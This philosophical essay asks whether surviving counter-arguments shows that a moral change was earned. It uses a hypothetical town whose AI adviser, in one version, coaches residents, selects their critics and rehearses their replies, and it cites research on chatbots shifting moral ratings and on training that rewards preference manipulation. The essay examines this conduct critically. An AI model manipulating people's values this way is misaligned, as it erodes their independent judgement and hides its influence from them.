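# Robustness to counter-argument as a test of whether a moral update was earned

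## What it means for a moral update to be earned

A moral update is a change in what a person or community believes to be right, wrong, good or bad. Some updates happen because somebody learned something. Others happen because of pressure, flattery or repetition, which would have worked just as well for a worse view. One old proposal for telling the two apart is to present the person with the strongest objections to their new view and see whether they still hold it. This test is attractive because anyone can carry it out, but a capable teacher can also anticipate the objections and prepare the person for them.

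In a hypothetical town, residents have used an AI system for ten years as an adviser on household budgets, school policy and council disputes. At the start, few of them believed it was wrong for parents to give their own children large advantages over other people's children. The adviser has since persuaded them that it is. They still think it is fine to read to a child at bedtime, but they now think it is wrong to buy a place at a better school or pay the deposit on a grown child's first house.

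In version A, the adviser argued openly. It explained its reasons, put the opposing case as well as it could, and sent residents to hear people who disagreed. Some residents came back and persuaded it to drop parts of its first proposal. In version B, the adviser coached the residents. It told them in advance what critics would say, gave them replies to rehearse, and helped choose which critics came to town. Today the two versions look alike to an outsider. When a visitor objects that love for one's own child is where all care for others begins, or that the rule punishes thrift, residents in both versions have an answer ready that the visitor cannot easily rebut.

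The adviser in this story is the teacher, whoever brings an update about. A parent, a church or a school could fill the same role. The town is the learner, the person or community whose moral view changes. The visitors are challengers, who present the learner with objections. A survival test exposes a moral update to objections to judge from the outcome whether the learner earned it.

### Three meanings of "earned"

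Most people would probably say that the residents in version A earned their view and those in version B did not, but it is harder to say what "earned" means here. It could mean that the new view is true (or correct by whatever standard applies to moral views), that the learner is justified in holding it (roughly, has good reasons for it), or that the learner reached it by their own reasoning.

The two towns hold the same view, so its truth can't be what distinguishes them. A belief can also be true but unjustified, or justified but false, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* explains. Someone who believes that the sky is blue because a horoscope said so has a true belief and no good reason for it. A physicist of the late 1700s who accepted Newton's mechanics had excellent reasons, but Einstein later showed that the theory was wrong. The same distinction applies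 to moral beliefs. A man who turned against slavery in 1800 on an astrologer's advice was right about slavery, but nobody would credit him with having learned that it was wrong.

Reasoning for oneself is also different from having a justified belief. A resident might think hard about school places on her own, make an arithmetic error and conclude that private tutoring is unjust. The reasoning is all hers, but it does not support the conclusion. Philosophers have argued more about the opposite case. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) discusses the philosopher Alison Hills's example of Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has noticed that eating it raises moral questions. She asks a friend she knows to be reliable, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she accepts this without thinking further. Her belief has decent support, since reliable people are usually right, but she did none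 of the reasoning herself.

Hills thinks this is a failing because adults who can think about moral questions have strong reasons to do so themselves. Sliwa replies that adults take moral advice all the time and are often right to. For example, an engaged couple might wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer parents for more money towards the wedding. They know their own interests may bias their judgement, so they ask a friend who has nothing at stake. Some people are also better at spotting unfairness, much as an experienced doctor is better at reading an X-ray. On this account, whatever bothers us about Eleanor comes from something like her ignorance of an important moral matter or how controversial the question is, rather than from her reliance on a friend's word.

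The dispute matters for the town because any community that listens to an adviser for ten years will take some things on trust. If trust alone disqualified an update, version A would fail along with version B, and so would most of what people learn about morality from parents and friends. A workable definition therefore can't require learners to reason alone. An update is earned if it happened because the learner responded to good reasons, and not through influence that would have worked whatever the reasons were.

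The last clause matters most, and applying it means asking whether the learner would still have changed if the reasons had been bad. If the adviser's main argument had rested on a false claim about how many children lose out when others buy school places, there is a fair chance that the residents in version A would have balked, because they heard from people with every motive to expose the mistake. In version B the same rehearsals would still have led them to the new view, and might have led them just as easily to the opposite one. Eleanor does better on this test than one might expect. If she would stop listening once her friend began to talk nonsense, her belief responds to a reason, the friend's reliability, even though she could not defend vegetarianism for five minutes. In this sense an update can be more or less earned, and being earned does not settle whether the new view is true.

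### Legitimate and illegitimate value change

A similar distinction has become important in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. Nora Ammann (2023) argued in *Premise one*, part of the essay sequence *The Value Change Problem*, that human values are malleable. Ammann reasoned that people are not born with a complete picture of the world, so they eventually meet situations on which they have no evaluative stance. Forming a stance on something new means acquiring a value. One value can also replace another, as when a meat-eater becomes a vegetarian for the animals' sake, or a value can become more refined, as when someone who thought honesty meant saying nothing false comes to think it also forbids misleading people with true statements.

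A sceptic can answer that only shallow values change. A person who wants the yellow box because it holds chocolates will lose interest when the chocolates are gone, and every apparent change of values may likewise be a new route to some fixed end such as pleasure. Ammann objects that one can always invent a deeper constant value to explain away any change, and that a theory that fits every possible case explains none of them. That seems right, but it shows only that the sceptic's theory is empty, and someone might still produce a version that makes predictions. The dispute matters little for the town, because the residents' view about parents changed whether or not some deeper concern for fairness stayed the same.

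Some value changes are legitimate and others are not, as three characters who all end up loving jazz illustrate. Daniel finds it dull, suspects he is missing something, and spends weeks listening until he hears what his friend hears. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion and drugs on its members. Finley watches whatever a video platform recommends and within weeks is obsessed with jazz. Loving jazz is harmless in all three cases, so any objection to Elsa's change must concern how it came about. Ammann suggests that legitimacy depends on how far the person determined the process, including whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have stopped listening at any time, but the cult took that ability from Elsa. Finley falls somewhere in between, since nobody forced him to watch, but the platform chose the videos for commercial reasons and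 may have made them hard to stop watching.

Legitimacy of this kind is a property of the procedure. Ammann accepts that requiring it would rule out pressing a button that made everyone on earth peaceful, unless the people affected had some way of backing out. Ammann offers the account as a starting point, to be tried on harder cases such as parenting and education.

It overlaps with the idea of an earned update without matching it. A person might steer freely, at every step, towards a flattering belief that no good reason supports. A pupil who may not leave the classroom can still follow a proof and be convinced by it. The first change is self-determined and unearned; the second is earned although the pupil had little control over the lesson. Version B of the town is awkward on either account. Nobody drugged the residents or barred the door, and any of them could have cancelled a coaching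 session, so they look more like Finley than like Elsa. What the coaching weakened was their ability to notice that they might want to cancel. (Some philosophers go further and hold that a belief's history decides whether it is one's own at all.)

The remaining premise is that AI systems increasingly affect how people's values change. When Ammann wrote, the best examples were recommender systems, but there is now more direct evidence. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, for instance a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. Participants then talked to a chatbot for five minutes about each of four such acts. The chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated the act above five, and for strictness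 if the rating was below five. When it argued for leniency, ratings fell from about 7.5 to 7.0 and were 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, they rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 two weeks later. For four other acts, participants chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs, and their ratings barely moved.

The design has a weakness, because extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people answer a second time. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle or past it, while the comparison ratings started near the middle and had less room to drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but the sample was small, and a larger study that set the direction at random would be a better test. Even if they are right, the chatbot chose its side based on where the participant had started, not on which side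 had the better arguments, and this is uncomfortably close to influence that works regardless of the reasons.

A system may change people's values even if its designer doesn't want it to. Standard training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) showed that when preferences can shift, common practices may reward a system for shifting them, because a person who has come to want what the system provides is easier to satisfy. Ammann's conclusion, as stated in the workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, is that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor block legitimate value change. An adviser that refused to disturb anyone's moral opinions would meet the first requirement but might violate the second.

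### Why anyone wants an outward test

Asking the residents whether they earned their view is an unreliable test, because a successful influence on someone's values also changes the judgement they would use to detect it. A buyer who believes a lie about a used car finds out when the engine fails, because the lie didn't change the buyer's idea of a good engine. A resident who has come to see paid tutoring as theft will look back on the ten years and approve of them, though her younger self might have been appalled. Each self judges by the values she has at the time, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* suggests there may be no definitive answer to which set of preferences an AI system should serve when they differ.

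This problem arose in *Who's in Charge?*, for which Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They looked for cases in which the assistant had distorted a user's beliefs, actions or value judgements. A conversation counted as a distorted value judgement only if it showed that the user had adopted a moral stance from the assistant and later regretted or disowned it because of the assistant's influence. They found no distorted value judgements, but they found distorted beliefs in about 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in about 0.018%. The classifier's instructions distinguished distorted value judgements from "genuine moral learning", in which the user reflects on what the assistant said and feels that the new view fits their own values. Relief, clarity, or saying "I've decided" instead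 of "you convinced me" counted as evidence of learning.

Sharma and colleagues caution that finding no distortion does not mean there was none, since people who come to regret a conversation may never return to say so. A more fundamental problem is that people who have been thoroughly persuaded feel no regret. The residents of version B feel clear about their view, say they decided it for themselves, and would pass for genuine learners under those instructions.

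People can be wrong even about their own recent opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with moral statements on a clipboard. A hidden slip of paper then peeled away and left two of the statements reversed, so that someone who had agreed with forbidding mass surveillance of e-mail now appeared to have agreed with permitting it. When the experimenters asked participants to read out and explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had marked minutes earlier, as judged by three raters who did not know the original answers. Participants who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing the reversals.

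These reversals had lasted only minutes and nobody argued against them, so the experiment cannot show how well they would have stood up to criticism. It does count against trusting a person's own account of where a view came from, or how fluently they explain it. Testing whether the view survives counter-argument is appealing because it relies less on the learner's feelings about the view.

### The survival test

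In the simplest version of the test, someone presents the learner with the strongest objections to their new view. It counts as evidence that the learner earned the update if they still hold the view afterwards, and as evidence against if they give it up. The strongest objections are those that the view's most capable sincere opponents would make, stated as they would state them.

Both versions of the town pass. If the residents of version B did not earn their view, the test has made a mistake about them, and it can make mistakes in the other direction too. An unearned view may survive because:

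- the teacher prepared the learner to resist the objections, usually by refuting weaker versions of them first (pre-inoculation);
- the teacher controlled which objections reached the learner;
- the challengers missed the fault for the same reason as the learner, perhaps because they had the same teacher;
- the teacher could out-argue every challenger, whichever side was right;
- the learner was not really listening, or had too much pride invested to back down;
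- the view happens to be true and the objections to it are bad, although the learner came to it through pressure.

An earned view may fail because:

- the learner once had good reasons and has forgotten them, or cannot put them into words;
- the learner sensibly relied on a trustworthy source, as Eleanor did, and has no arguments of their own to offer;
- the challenger argued badly but with more skill than the learner could match;
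- the objection rested on a false claim that the learner had no means of checking;
- the learner gave way out of politeness, tiredness or fear.

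## The argument from survival in Socrates, Mill and Peirce

The reasoning behind the survival test long predates AI. Socrates trusted a moral view because nobody had refuted it. John Stuart Mill held that people may rely on an opinion only while others are free to contradict it, and Charles Sanders Peirce predicted that beliefs shielded from criticism will eventually fail. All three asked whether a view is true or fit to rely on, which differs slightly from asking whether the learner earned it. Their arguments still bear on the test because each depends on conditions that a teacher can meet or undermine.

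### Socrates and the tyrant

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates defends a claim that his companions find absurd, that doing wrong is worse for a person than suffering it. Polus, a student of rhetoric, answers with the example of Archelaus, who became ruler of Macedonia by murdering his uncle, his cousin and his seven-year-old brother. Polus thinks that Archelaus is plainly happy and that anyone in Athens would agree. Socrates concedes that almost everyone would, but replies that this does not prove the point, since a crowd of false witnesses can defeat an honest man in court. The only witness whose agreement he wants is Polus.

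Socrates' method is the elenchus, a refutation that draws a contradiction from the opponent's own beliefs. Polus believes that suffering wrong is worse than doing it, but he admits that doing wrong is more shameful. Socrates gets him to agree that things are fine because they are pleasant or good, and shameful because they are painful or bad. If doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it, then it must be either more painful or worse. Wrongdoers do not feel more pain than their victims, so doing wrong must be worse, the opposite of what Polus first said.

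Polus gives in, although he could have objected. When Socrates introduces the idea, he says beautiful bodies please the people who look at them. By the same reasoning, wrongdoing might be foul because it pains the people who see it, but Socrates asks only whether it pains the wrongdoer. A sharper opponent might have noticed this, so the concession is partly evidence of Polus's skill in argument.

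Callicles, an Athenian who has been listening, thinks instead that Polus lost because he was ashamed to say what he really believed. He says that doing wrong is fouler than suffering it only by convention, and that suffering it is fouler by nature. In his view, the weak majority made the laws to restrain the strong, and they take the best of each generation in childhood, "like young lions", and charm them into believing that everyone should have an equal share.

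Late in the conversation, Socrates says that "reasons of steel and adamant" hold his conclusion in place until somebody undoes them. He does not claim to know how the matter stands, but says that nobody he has met can deny his view without becoming ridiculous. His stated premises are that he has put the view to many people who wanted to reject it and that all of them failed. The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that at least one of them would probably have succeeded if the view were false.

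The argument relies mostly on an unstated premise, that whatever nobody has refuted is true. Socrates told Polus earlier that the truth is never refuted, but even if he was right, the premise does not follow. Potter (1993), in *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth*, points out that a belief can last because it is true or because the arguments against it were weak.

Plato gives Socrates a partial answer to this worry. Socrates compares a good challenger to the stone used to test gold, and says that anyone who tests a soul needs knowledge, goodwill and frankness. He says that Polus and his teacher Gorgias were too bashful, but that Callicles has all three qualities, so any view on which Callicles agrees with him must be true. By that standard, the most important test was never finished. Callicles soon starts answering only to let the argument finish and to please Gorgias. He then tells Socrates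 to carry on alone, and Socrates has to answer his own questions before he makes his claim about never having met a successful opponent. A little later, Callicles says that the argument somehow seems right but that he doesn't quite believe it. Socrates blames Callicles' love of the Athenian public and predicts that going over the same questions more often, and better, would convince him. He may be right.

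### The problem of the elenchus

The classicist Gregory Vlastos gave the standard modern account of the elenchus in 1983, and David Wolfsdorf's survey *Socratic Philosophizing* follows the dispute it started. On Vlastos's account, someone asserts a thesis, Socrates gets them to agree to further claims, and those claims together entail that the thesis is false. In another dialogue, Charmides says that sound-mindedness is restraint, but he also agrees that sound-mindedness is always a fine thing and that restraint sometimes isn't. These claims can't all be true, and Socrates and Charmides conclude that the definition is wrong. But Charmides could have kept his definition and decided that restraint is always fine. The contradiction shows that at least one of the claims is false without showing which. Vlastos called this the problem of the elenchus. Callicles exploits it by keeping Polus's thesis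 and rejecting the admission that doing wrong is fouler.

The survival test has the same difficulty. Suppose a visitor persuades a resident of the town that her new view about buying school places conflicts with her belief that parents may read to their children at bedtime. She could give up either one. If she gives up the belief about bedtime reading, her new view survives, but nothing in the conversation shows that she dropped the right belief.

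Vlastos tried to solve the problem by supplying two assumptions that Socrates never argues for:

- (A) Anyone who holds a false moral belief also holds true beliefs that entail its negation.
- (B) Socrates' own moral beliefs are consistent.

Together, (A) and (B) imply that all of Socrates' moral beliefs are true. If one were false, then by (A) he would also hold true beliefs that contradicted it, so his beliefs would be inconsistent, contrary to (B). (A) also implies that whatever premise an opponent like Callicles rejects, he will still hold some true belief from which Socrates can start again. Vlastos thought Socrates trusted (A) because it had always held in his experience.

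Richard Kraut replied that Socrates needed neither assumption, because every argument starts from premises that nobody has defended, and premises that seem plainly right are good enough. Kraut also found (A) extravagant, since Socrates had a limited number of arguments and could not know that he would find a new one every time an opponent retreated. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith objected that experience could never support (A), because the elenchus reveals conflicts among beliefs, whereas (A) is about which of them are true. As Wolfsdorf recounts, Vlastos soon conceded that (A) appears only in *Gorgias*, and that Plato must quickly have seen that it was hopeless to justify (A) by induction. Vlastos came to call (A) Plato's gift to Socrates (quoted in Bryn Mawr Classical Review, 1994).

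Without (A), it is unclear what a consistent set of beliefs is worth. Everyone has some false beliefs without knowing which, so Davidson warns in *Plato's Philosopher* that making a person's beliefs consistent may reduce their knowledge as easily as increase it. Potter describes how this could happen when a person holds a false belief and only one true belief that would expose it, and resolves the conflict by discarding the true one. The remaining beliefs are consistent, so no elenchus will reveal the mistake.

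Irwin, in *The Strangeness of Socrates*, says that Socrates' method can support his own views only if the people he questions start from fairly reasonable beliefs, answer honestly, and have moral judgement that is reliable but open to correction, so that they end up with more reasonable views. Irwin adds that the discussions were one-sided, because the others lacked Socrates' skill in argument. A view that a highly skilled questioner defends against weaker opponents may survive because of the questioner's skill.

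Probably the best defence of Socrates, which Brickhouse and Smith later developed, rests on the whole history of his conversations. He questioned many people, and those who held the opposite view always gave way, apparently because their deepest moral beliefs agreed with his. But Callicles' story about the young lions suggests another explanation. If Athens taught all its citizens from childhood that wrongdoing is shameful, everyone Socrates met would grant him that premise, and his unbroken record would show how well the city had taught them.

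A teacher with enough time could also make (A) false. The town's residents presumably once believed that parents owe more to their own children than to other people's, and a visitor could have argued from that belief against the new view. If the adviser has talked them out of that belief too, the visitor can no longer use the premise most likely to persuade them.

### Mill and the freedom to contradict

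In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), Mill applied the idea to a whole society. He began from the fact that people, and even whole ages, can be wrong. Even Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered as wise and humane as any ruler in history, persecuted the Christians. Mill then asked why human opinion is not worse than it is, and answered that people can correct their mistakes through experience and discussion. Discussion is needed because few facts can be understood without someone to explain them. If the value of human judgement depends on people being able to correct it, they may rely on it only while they have the means to do so.

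Mill concluded that we may presume an opinion true when everybody has had the chance to contest it and nobody has refuted it, but not in order to stop people contesting it. He thought even Newton's physics would deserve less confidence if no one could question it, and that our best-supported beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". He added that this still leaves us well short of certainty, and Einstein successfully challenged Newton's physics about fifty years later.

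Mill seems too quick to treat an invitation that nobody accepts much like one that somebody accepts without success, since only the second tests the view. Critics may stay away because they have no good objections, but they may also be busy, afraid or unaware of it.

Mill had good reason to think that objections matter more in morals than in mathematics. A student of geometry can learn the proofs without meeting anyone who denies the theorems, because there is no case against them. Moral and political questions have arguments on both sides, and Mill estimated that three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of explaining away what seems to favour its rivals. People who can't answer the objections therefore lack most of the grounds for their own view.

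Mill's argument depends on debate being open in practice as well as in law. By his time England seldom punished people for their opinions, but social disapproval still kept many of them quiet, and he thought that denying someone a living was as effective as prison. He also rejected Samuel Johnson's idea that persecution is a test that truth always passes. By his count the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities crushed it each time. A doctrine may therefore be true even if it disappears under persecution, and one that dominates because its opponents are afraid has not been tested. If the town's residents shun anyone who pays for a school place, ten years without open dissent is weak evidence for their view.

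The argument also needs hearers who can change their minds. Mill reckoned that ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge any question that is not self-evident. A view might then survive in a community because few people could follow the objections. His answer depended on habits more than talent. He thought someone's judgement deserves confidence if they have listened to everything that can be said against them, accepted what was right in it, and worked out what was wrong with the rest. This is the closest he came to the idea of an earned belief. He considered a true opinion just one more superstition if a person held it as a prejudice that no argument could change.

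He was also particular about who should present the objections. It is not enough for learners to hear them from their own teachers, in the teachers' words and with the teachers' refutations attached. They must hear them from people who actually believe them and will do their utmost for them. Version B of the town breaks this rule almost to the letter, because the adviser told residents what critics would say and supplied the replies. Mill's own example of the devil's advocate, the official who argues against a proposed saint on behalf of the Catholic Church, falls short as well, since the advocate need not believe the case. (Psychologists have since compared sincere dissent with dissent that someone has been told to perform.)

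Mill allowed a substitute where a view no longer had real opponents. He wanted teachers to make the difficulties of a question as vivid to learners as if an eager opponent were pressing them, and he cited Plato's dialogues as a model. This is sensible advice for an honest teacher, but it puts the teacher back in control of how well the imaginary opponent argues.

### Peirce and the method of authority

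Mill believed that suppression could hold back the truth for centuries, but Peirce gave a reason for thinking that suppression must eventually fail. In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), he treated doubt as an irritation and inquiry as the struggle to replace it with settled belief, and he asked which ways of settling belief last. The simplest is to cling to what one already believes and avoid anything that might disturb it. This fails because people live among others who think differently, and it occurs to them that other people's opinions may be as good as their own. Unless people live as hermits, Peirce wrote, they will influence one another's opinions, so the problem is how to settle belief in the whole community.

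A state might try to solve that problem by what Peirce called the method of authority. It creates an institution that constantly repeats correct doctrines to the people, teaches them to the young, and has the power to stop anyone from teaching or expressing contrary ones. The institution also keeps people ignorant of reasons to think otherwise and stirs up their hatred of unusual opinions. Peirce considered this method far better than individual stubbornness and admitted that it had produced some majestic results.

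Peirce thought the method of authority fails because no institution can regulate opinion on every subject, so it has to concentrate on the most important doctrines and leave the rest alone. This does no damage as long as people don't let one opinion influence another, but even in the most tightly controlled society a few will make the connections. They notice that other countries and other ages have believed quite different things, and that only the accident of their upbringing made them believe what they do, and they begin to doubt. Peirce held that when people discover that one of their beliefs depends on "any circumstance extraneous to the facts", they will really doubt it, and it will stop being a belief.

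If Peirce was right, beliefs would eventually face the survival test without anyone arranging it. But people do not always react as he expected. Mill had also observed that the causes that made a man a Churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking, and that this never troubles the man. Peirce's argument requires only a few people to be troubled, but an institution can ignore or silence them, as Mill's list of failed reformations shows. Peirce himself suspected that authority would always govern the mass of mankind.

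Peirce's claim about the limits of control also reflects the institutions he knew. A nineteenth-century church had too few priests to discuss everything with everyone. The town's adviser talks to residents about household budgets, school policy and council disputes, and it could detect when an opinion on one of these subjects had started to unsettle an opinion on another, so it might keep the method of authority going for much longer. Even if an unearned view must collapse "in the end", Peirce's argument gives no reason to expect this within ten years, or within the lifetime of anyone who holds the view.

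### Misak on moral truth

The philosopher Cheryl Misak has applied Peirce's approach to moral truth. In *Reclaiming Pluralism from the Truth Pluralist*, Misak (2026) says that a true belief is one that experience and argument would never overturn, however far people investigated and debated. Moral beliefs can be true in this sense without requiring peculiar moral objects. Misak acknowledges that Peirce himself did not think his account of truth suited practical ethical problems.

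One of Misak's examples is the belief that it was cruel and racist of the police officer Derek Chauvin to kneel on George Floyd's neck until he died. The matter is not relative just because a police union may disagree. The test is whether people who examined all the evidence, and the motives of those making the various claims, would reach a point where "there is nothing else to think", a phrase Misak takes from the philosopher David Wiggins. Other moral questions may have no single answer. Misak could rightly give $1,000 to Oxfam, a local food bank or Doctors Without Borders, though it would be wrong to give it to a white supremacist group.

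This account links survival to truth more closely than Socrates or Mill did. Misak treats surviving any amount of further inquiry as part of what it is for a belief to be true, though she does not offer this as a strict definition of truth. No actual test comes close to that. The residents' view has survived the objections of the visitors who happened to come, while its truth would depend on every objection anyone could ever raise.

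Misak also adopts Wiggins's condition that agreement is a mark of truth only if the best explanation of why people came to agree, and still agree, is that the belief is true. Conspiracy theories and politics explain why some people think the earth is flat, while a wide range of evidence explains why others think it is round. So even a theory that ties truth this closely to survival requires asking why a belief survives. Residents in version B would say they oppose buying school places because it is wrong, just as Misak says of Chauvin's cruelty, and a critic would need to know about the coaching to answer them.

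As *Truth, Pragmatism, and Democracy* explains the account, to believe something is already to aim at a view that could withstand any future argument and evidence. Rydenfelt argues in *Democracy and Moral Inquiry* that the principle behind Misak's related defence of democracy rests on an implausibly narrow notion of belief. The objection has some merit, because some people seem to hold moral views mainly out of loyalty to a group, and such a view may outlast any number of objections without ever having depended on reasons.

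Another problem is that an elenchus would find nothing wrong with racists whose opinions are repugnant but consistent. *Pragmatism and Moral Objectivity* concludes that Peirce's approach solves this problem only in part. Misak replies that the neo-Nazi ignores what his policies would do to other people, and that anyone who disregards others' experience is not really seeking the truth. If that is right, the people a view would harm must be among its challengers. In the town, they would include parents who had saved for years to help their children.

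### Challenges that could have succeeded

The arguments of Socrates, Mill and Peirce all depend on challenges that could have succeeded. If the view was wrong, someone must have had a fair chance of finding the fault, stating it openly and persuading the learner. Any of these steps can fail on its own. Polus missed a flaw in the argument against him and, if Callicles was right, was also too ashamed to say what he thought. Mill's holder of a prejudice could hear a perfect objection and not be persuaded. If the chance of any step succeeding is close to zero, the view would have survived whether or not it was faulty, so its survival is hardly evidence. A severe test is one that the view would probably have failed if it were faulty.

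An outsider can seldom measure these chances directly, but past challenges sometimes provide evidence about them. In version A of the town, some residents talked to critics and then persuaded the adviser to drop parts of its first proposal, so at least some challenges there could succeed.

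## How much evidence survival gives

The philosophers of science Karl Popper and Deborah Mayo both asked how much credit a hypothesis deserves for passing a test. Their answers apply to the town if the hypothesis is that the residents earned their view about parents, and the evidence is that they still hold it after hearing the visitors' objections. Bayesian reasoning, which revises probabilities given new evidence, turns a passed test into a probability that the hypothesis is true, which neither philosopher wanted to do. We can use that probability to calculate how much coaching weakens the test.

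### Popper on corroboration

Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, held that no amount of observation can verify a theory. He thought scientists should ask what tests a theory has withstood, and he called it corroborated as long as it stands up to them. A theory gets no credit merely because nobody has refuted it yet, since anyone can invent any number of theories that fit the known facts. Corroboration depends on how severe the tests were, not on how many the theory passed. People have seen a great many black crows and made rather few measurements of the charge on an electron, but Popper considered the physicist Robert Millikan's value for that charge better corroborated than the claim that all crows are black, because a precise figure is easier to prove wrong. Palmists and soothsayers get little credit for their successes because they word their predictions so cautiously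 that they can hardly fail.

Popper gave a theory's first few successes much more weight than later ones of the same kind, although a success in a new area could still add a good deal. If the view has already survived nineteen visitors' complaints that the town's rule punishes thrift, surviving the same complaint from a twentieth adds almost nothing. A visitor who asks how the rule affects the parents of a disabled child who will need money all his life tests the view in a new area.

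Popper also required that a passed test come from a sincere attempt to refute the theory. *Severe testing with high-dimensional omics data for enhancing biomedical scientific discovery* quotes a passage in which he wrote that critics should look for faults where someone who knows the subject and the rival theories would expect them. In the town, the obvious place to look is the line residents draw between bedtime reading and school places. *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014) points out that sincerity is not enough by itself. A critic can try hard and still have no chance of finding the fault.

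Popper insisted that corroboration is not a probability, so he would not have said that the residents "probably" earned their view. A bold theory has more content about the world, which makes it less likely to be true beforehand and also allows it to become better corroborated. But his later formula for corroboration does use the probability of the evidence. It starts with how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, and subtracts how probable the evidence is anyway. By that measure, the residents' firmness counts for a lot if it is surprising, but for little if most people keep their views whatever visitors say.

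### Mayo on severity

Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, took over the idea of severity and complained that Popper never defined it adequately. His account depends on tests that would probably have exposed a false claim, but he would not call any method reliable, because that would have readmitted the inductive reasoning he rejected. Mayo is willing to. Her minimal requirement is that data which agree with a claim are no evidence for it if the method was practically guaranteed to produce agreement, true or not. She calls such a result "bad evidence, no test". Her stronger requirement has two parts:

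- the data agree with the claim;
- there was a high probability that the claim would not have passed so well if it were false.

One of her examples is Muriel Bristol-Roach, who told the statistician Ronald Fisher in the 1920s that tea tastes different if the milk goes in first. Suppose Bristol-Roach had judged 9 cups out of 16 correctly. That result would fit with her having some ability, but someone guessing would do at least as well about 40% of the time, so it would be poor evidence. (She actually got every cup right.) The residents' ready answers meet the first requirement in both versions of the town. Whether they meet the second depends on how often people who had not earned the view would answer just as well, and after enough coaching they nearly always would.

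Mayo also describes a medical scandal that resembles version B. Between 2007 and 2010, Duke University ran clinical trials of a model that supposedly predicted which chemotherapy would work for a given cancer patient. According to a student who raised the alarm, the developers had thrown out more than half the samples and checked the model only on those it fitted best. When researchers elsewhere kept the data for building the model separate from the data for checking it, they found its predictions no better than chance. An adviser that rehearses residents on the objections they will later meet similarly mixes preparation with testing, so the residents' success with those objections is only weak evidence of how they would handle a new one.

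Nobody could discover this from the residents' answers. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) explains that Mayo judges a result by the whole procedure behind it, including the unreported parts. The coaching sessions are one of those parts. Uncovering them would not prove the residents wrong about school places, because a claim can be true even if it was badly tested.

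Mayo's second requirement doesn't specify what would be true if the claim were false. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, object that nobody can say how severe a test is without naming a rival claim. One white swan is enough to decide whether 90% of swans are white or all of them are black, but it is almost no help in deciding whether 90% or fewer than 80% are white, which takes a large sample. Similarly, one angry visitor may be enough to distinguish an earned view from one that a resident took up last week to please a neighbour, but no use for distinguishing it from one that the adviser has rehearsed with her for years.

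### The odds after five challenges

The Bayesian version of the test names the rival and attaches numbers to both sides. By Bayes' theorem,

P(earned | survived) = P(survived | earned) × P(earned) / P(survived)

and the same equation holds with "unearned" in place of "earned". Dividing the first equation by the second gets rid of P(survived), which is hard to estimate, and leaves

odds after = odds before × P(survived | earned) / P(survived | unearned)

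Here the odds are the probability that the learner earned the update divided by the probability that they did not. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* notes, the evidence affects the odds in no other way. When a learner faces several challenges, the ratios multiply:

odds after five = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃ × LR₄ × LR₅

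Each ratio after the first must account for the learner having survived the earlier challenges. This makes no difference if the challenges are independent, meaning that surviving one doesn't change the chance of surviving the next, either among earned updates or among unearned ones.

The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. An outsider thinks the residents are as likely as not to have earned their view, so the odds start at 1 to 1. An earned update survives each challenge with probability 0.9, and an unearned one with probability 0.5. Each survival multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so five independent survivals raise them to 1.8⁵, or about 18.9 to 1. That is a probability of 18.9/19.9, or about 95%.

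| Situation | Earned update survives each | Unearned update survives each | Combined ratio | Probability of "earned" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coaching | 0.90 | 0.50 | 18.9 | 95% |
| Coaching | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Heavier coaching | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 43% |
| No coaching, but the five challenges are in effect one | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 64% |

In every row, a visitor would see residents who still hold their view after five objections. But with the heavier coaching, this is evidence against the update having been earned, because objections sometimes shake people who earned their view but hardly ever shake well-coached people.

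The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one in ten updates of this kind is earned, the five survivals in the first row raise the probability to about 68% instead of 95%. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) likewise argues that in science, surviving tests justifies accepting a hypothesis only if the tests are powerful enough, given how doubtful the hypothesis was beforehand.

### Coaching, failure and repetition

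Most of the evidence in the first row comes from the low figure for unearned updates. If earned updates never failed at all, the probability would rise only from 95% to 97%. If coaching raises the unearned figure to 0.88, residents would need to survive about 130 independent challenges to get back to 95%, and it is hard to believe that there are 130 different objections to the view. (How far coaching raises the figure in practice is a question for experiments.)

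Failing a challenge is also evidence. With the figures in the first row, if a resident gives up her view at the first challenge, the probability that she had earned it falls from 50% to about 17%. If earned updates survive a challenge only 60% of the time, it falls only to 44%. Requiring an update to survive all five challenges would reject about four in ten earned updates, even if they survive each challenge 90% of the time. With the heavier coaching, giving up the view at the first challenge instead raises the probability that it was earned to 67%.

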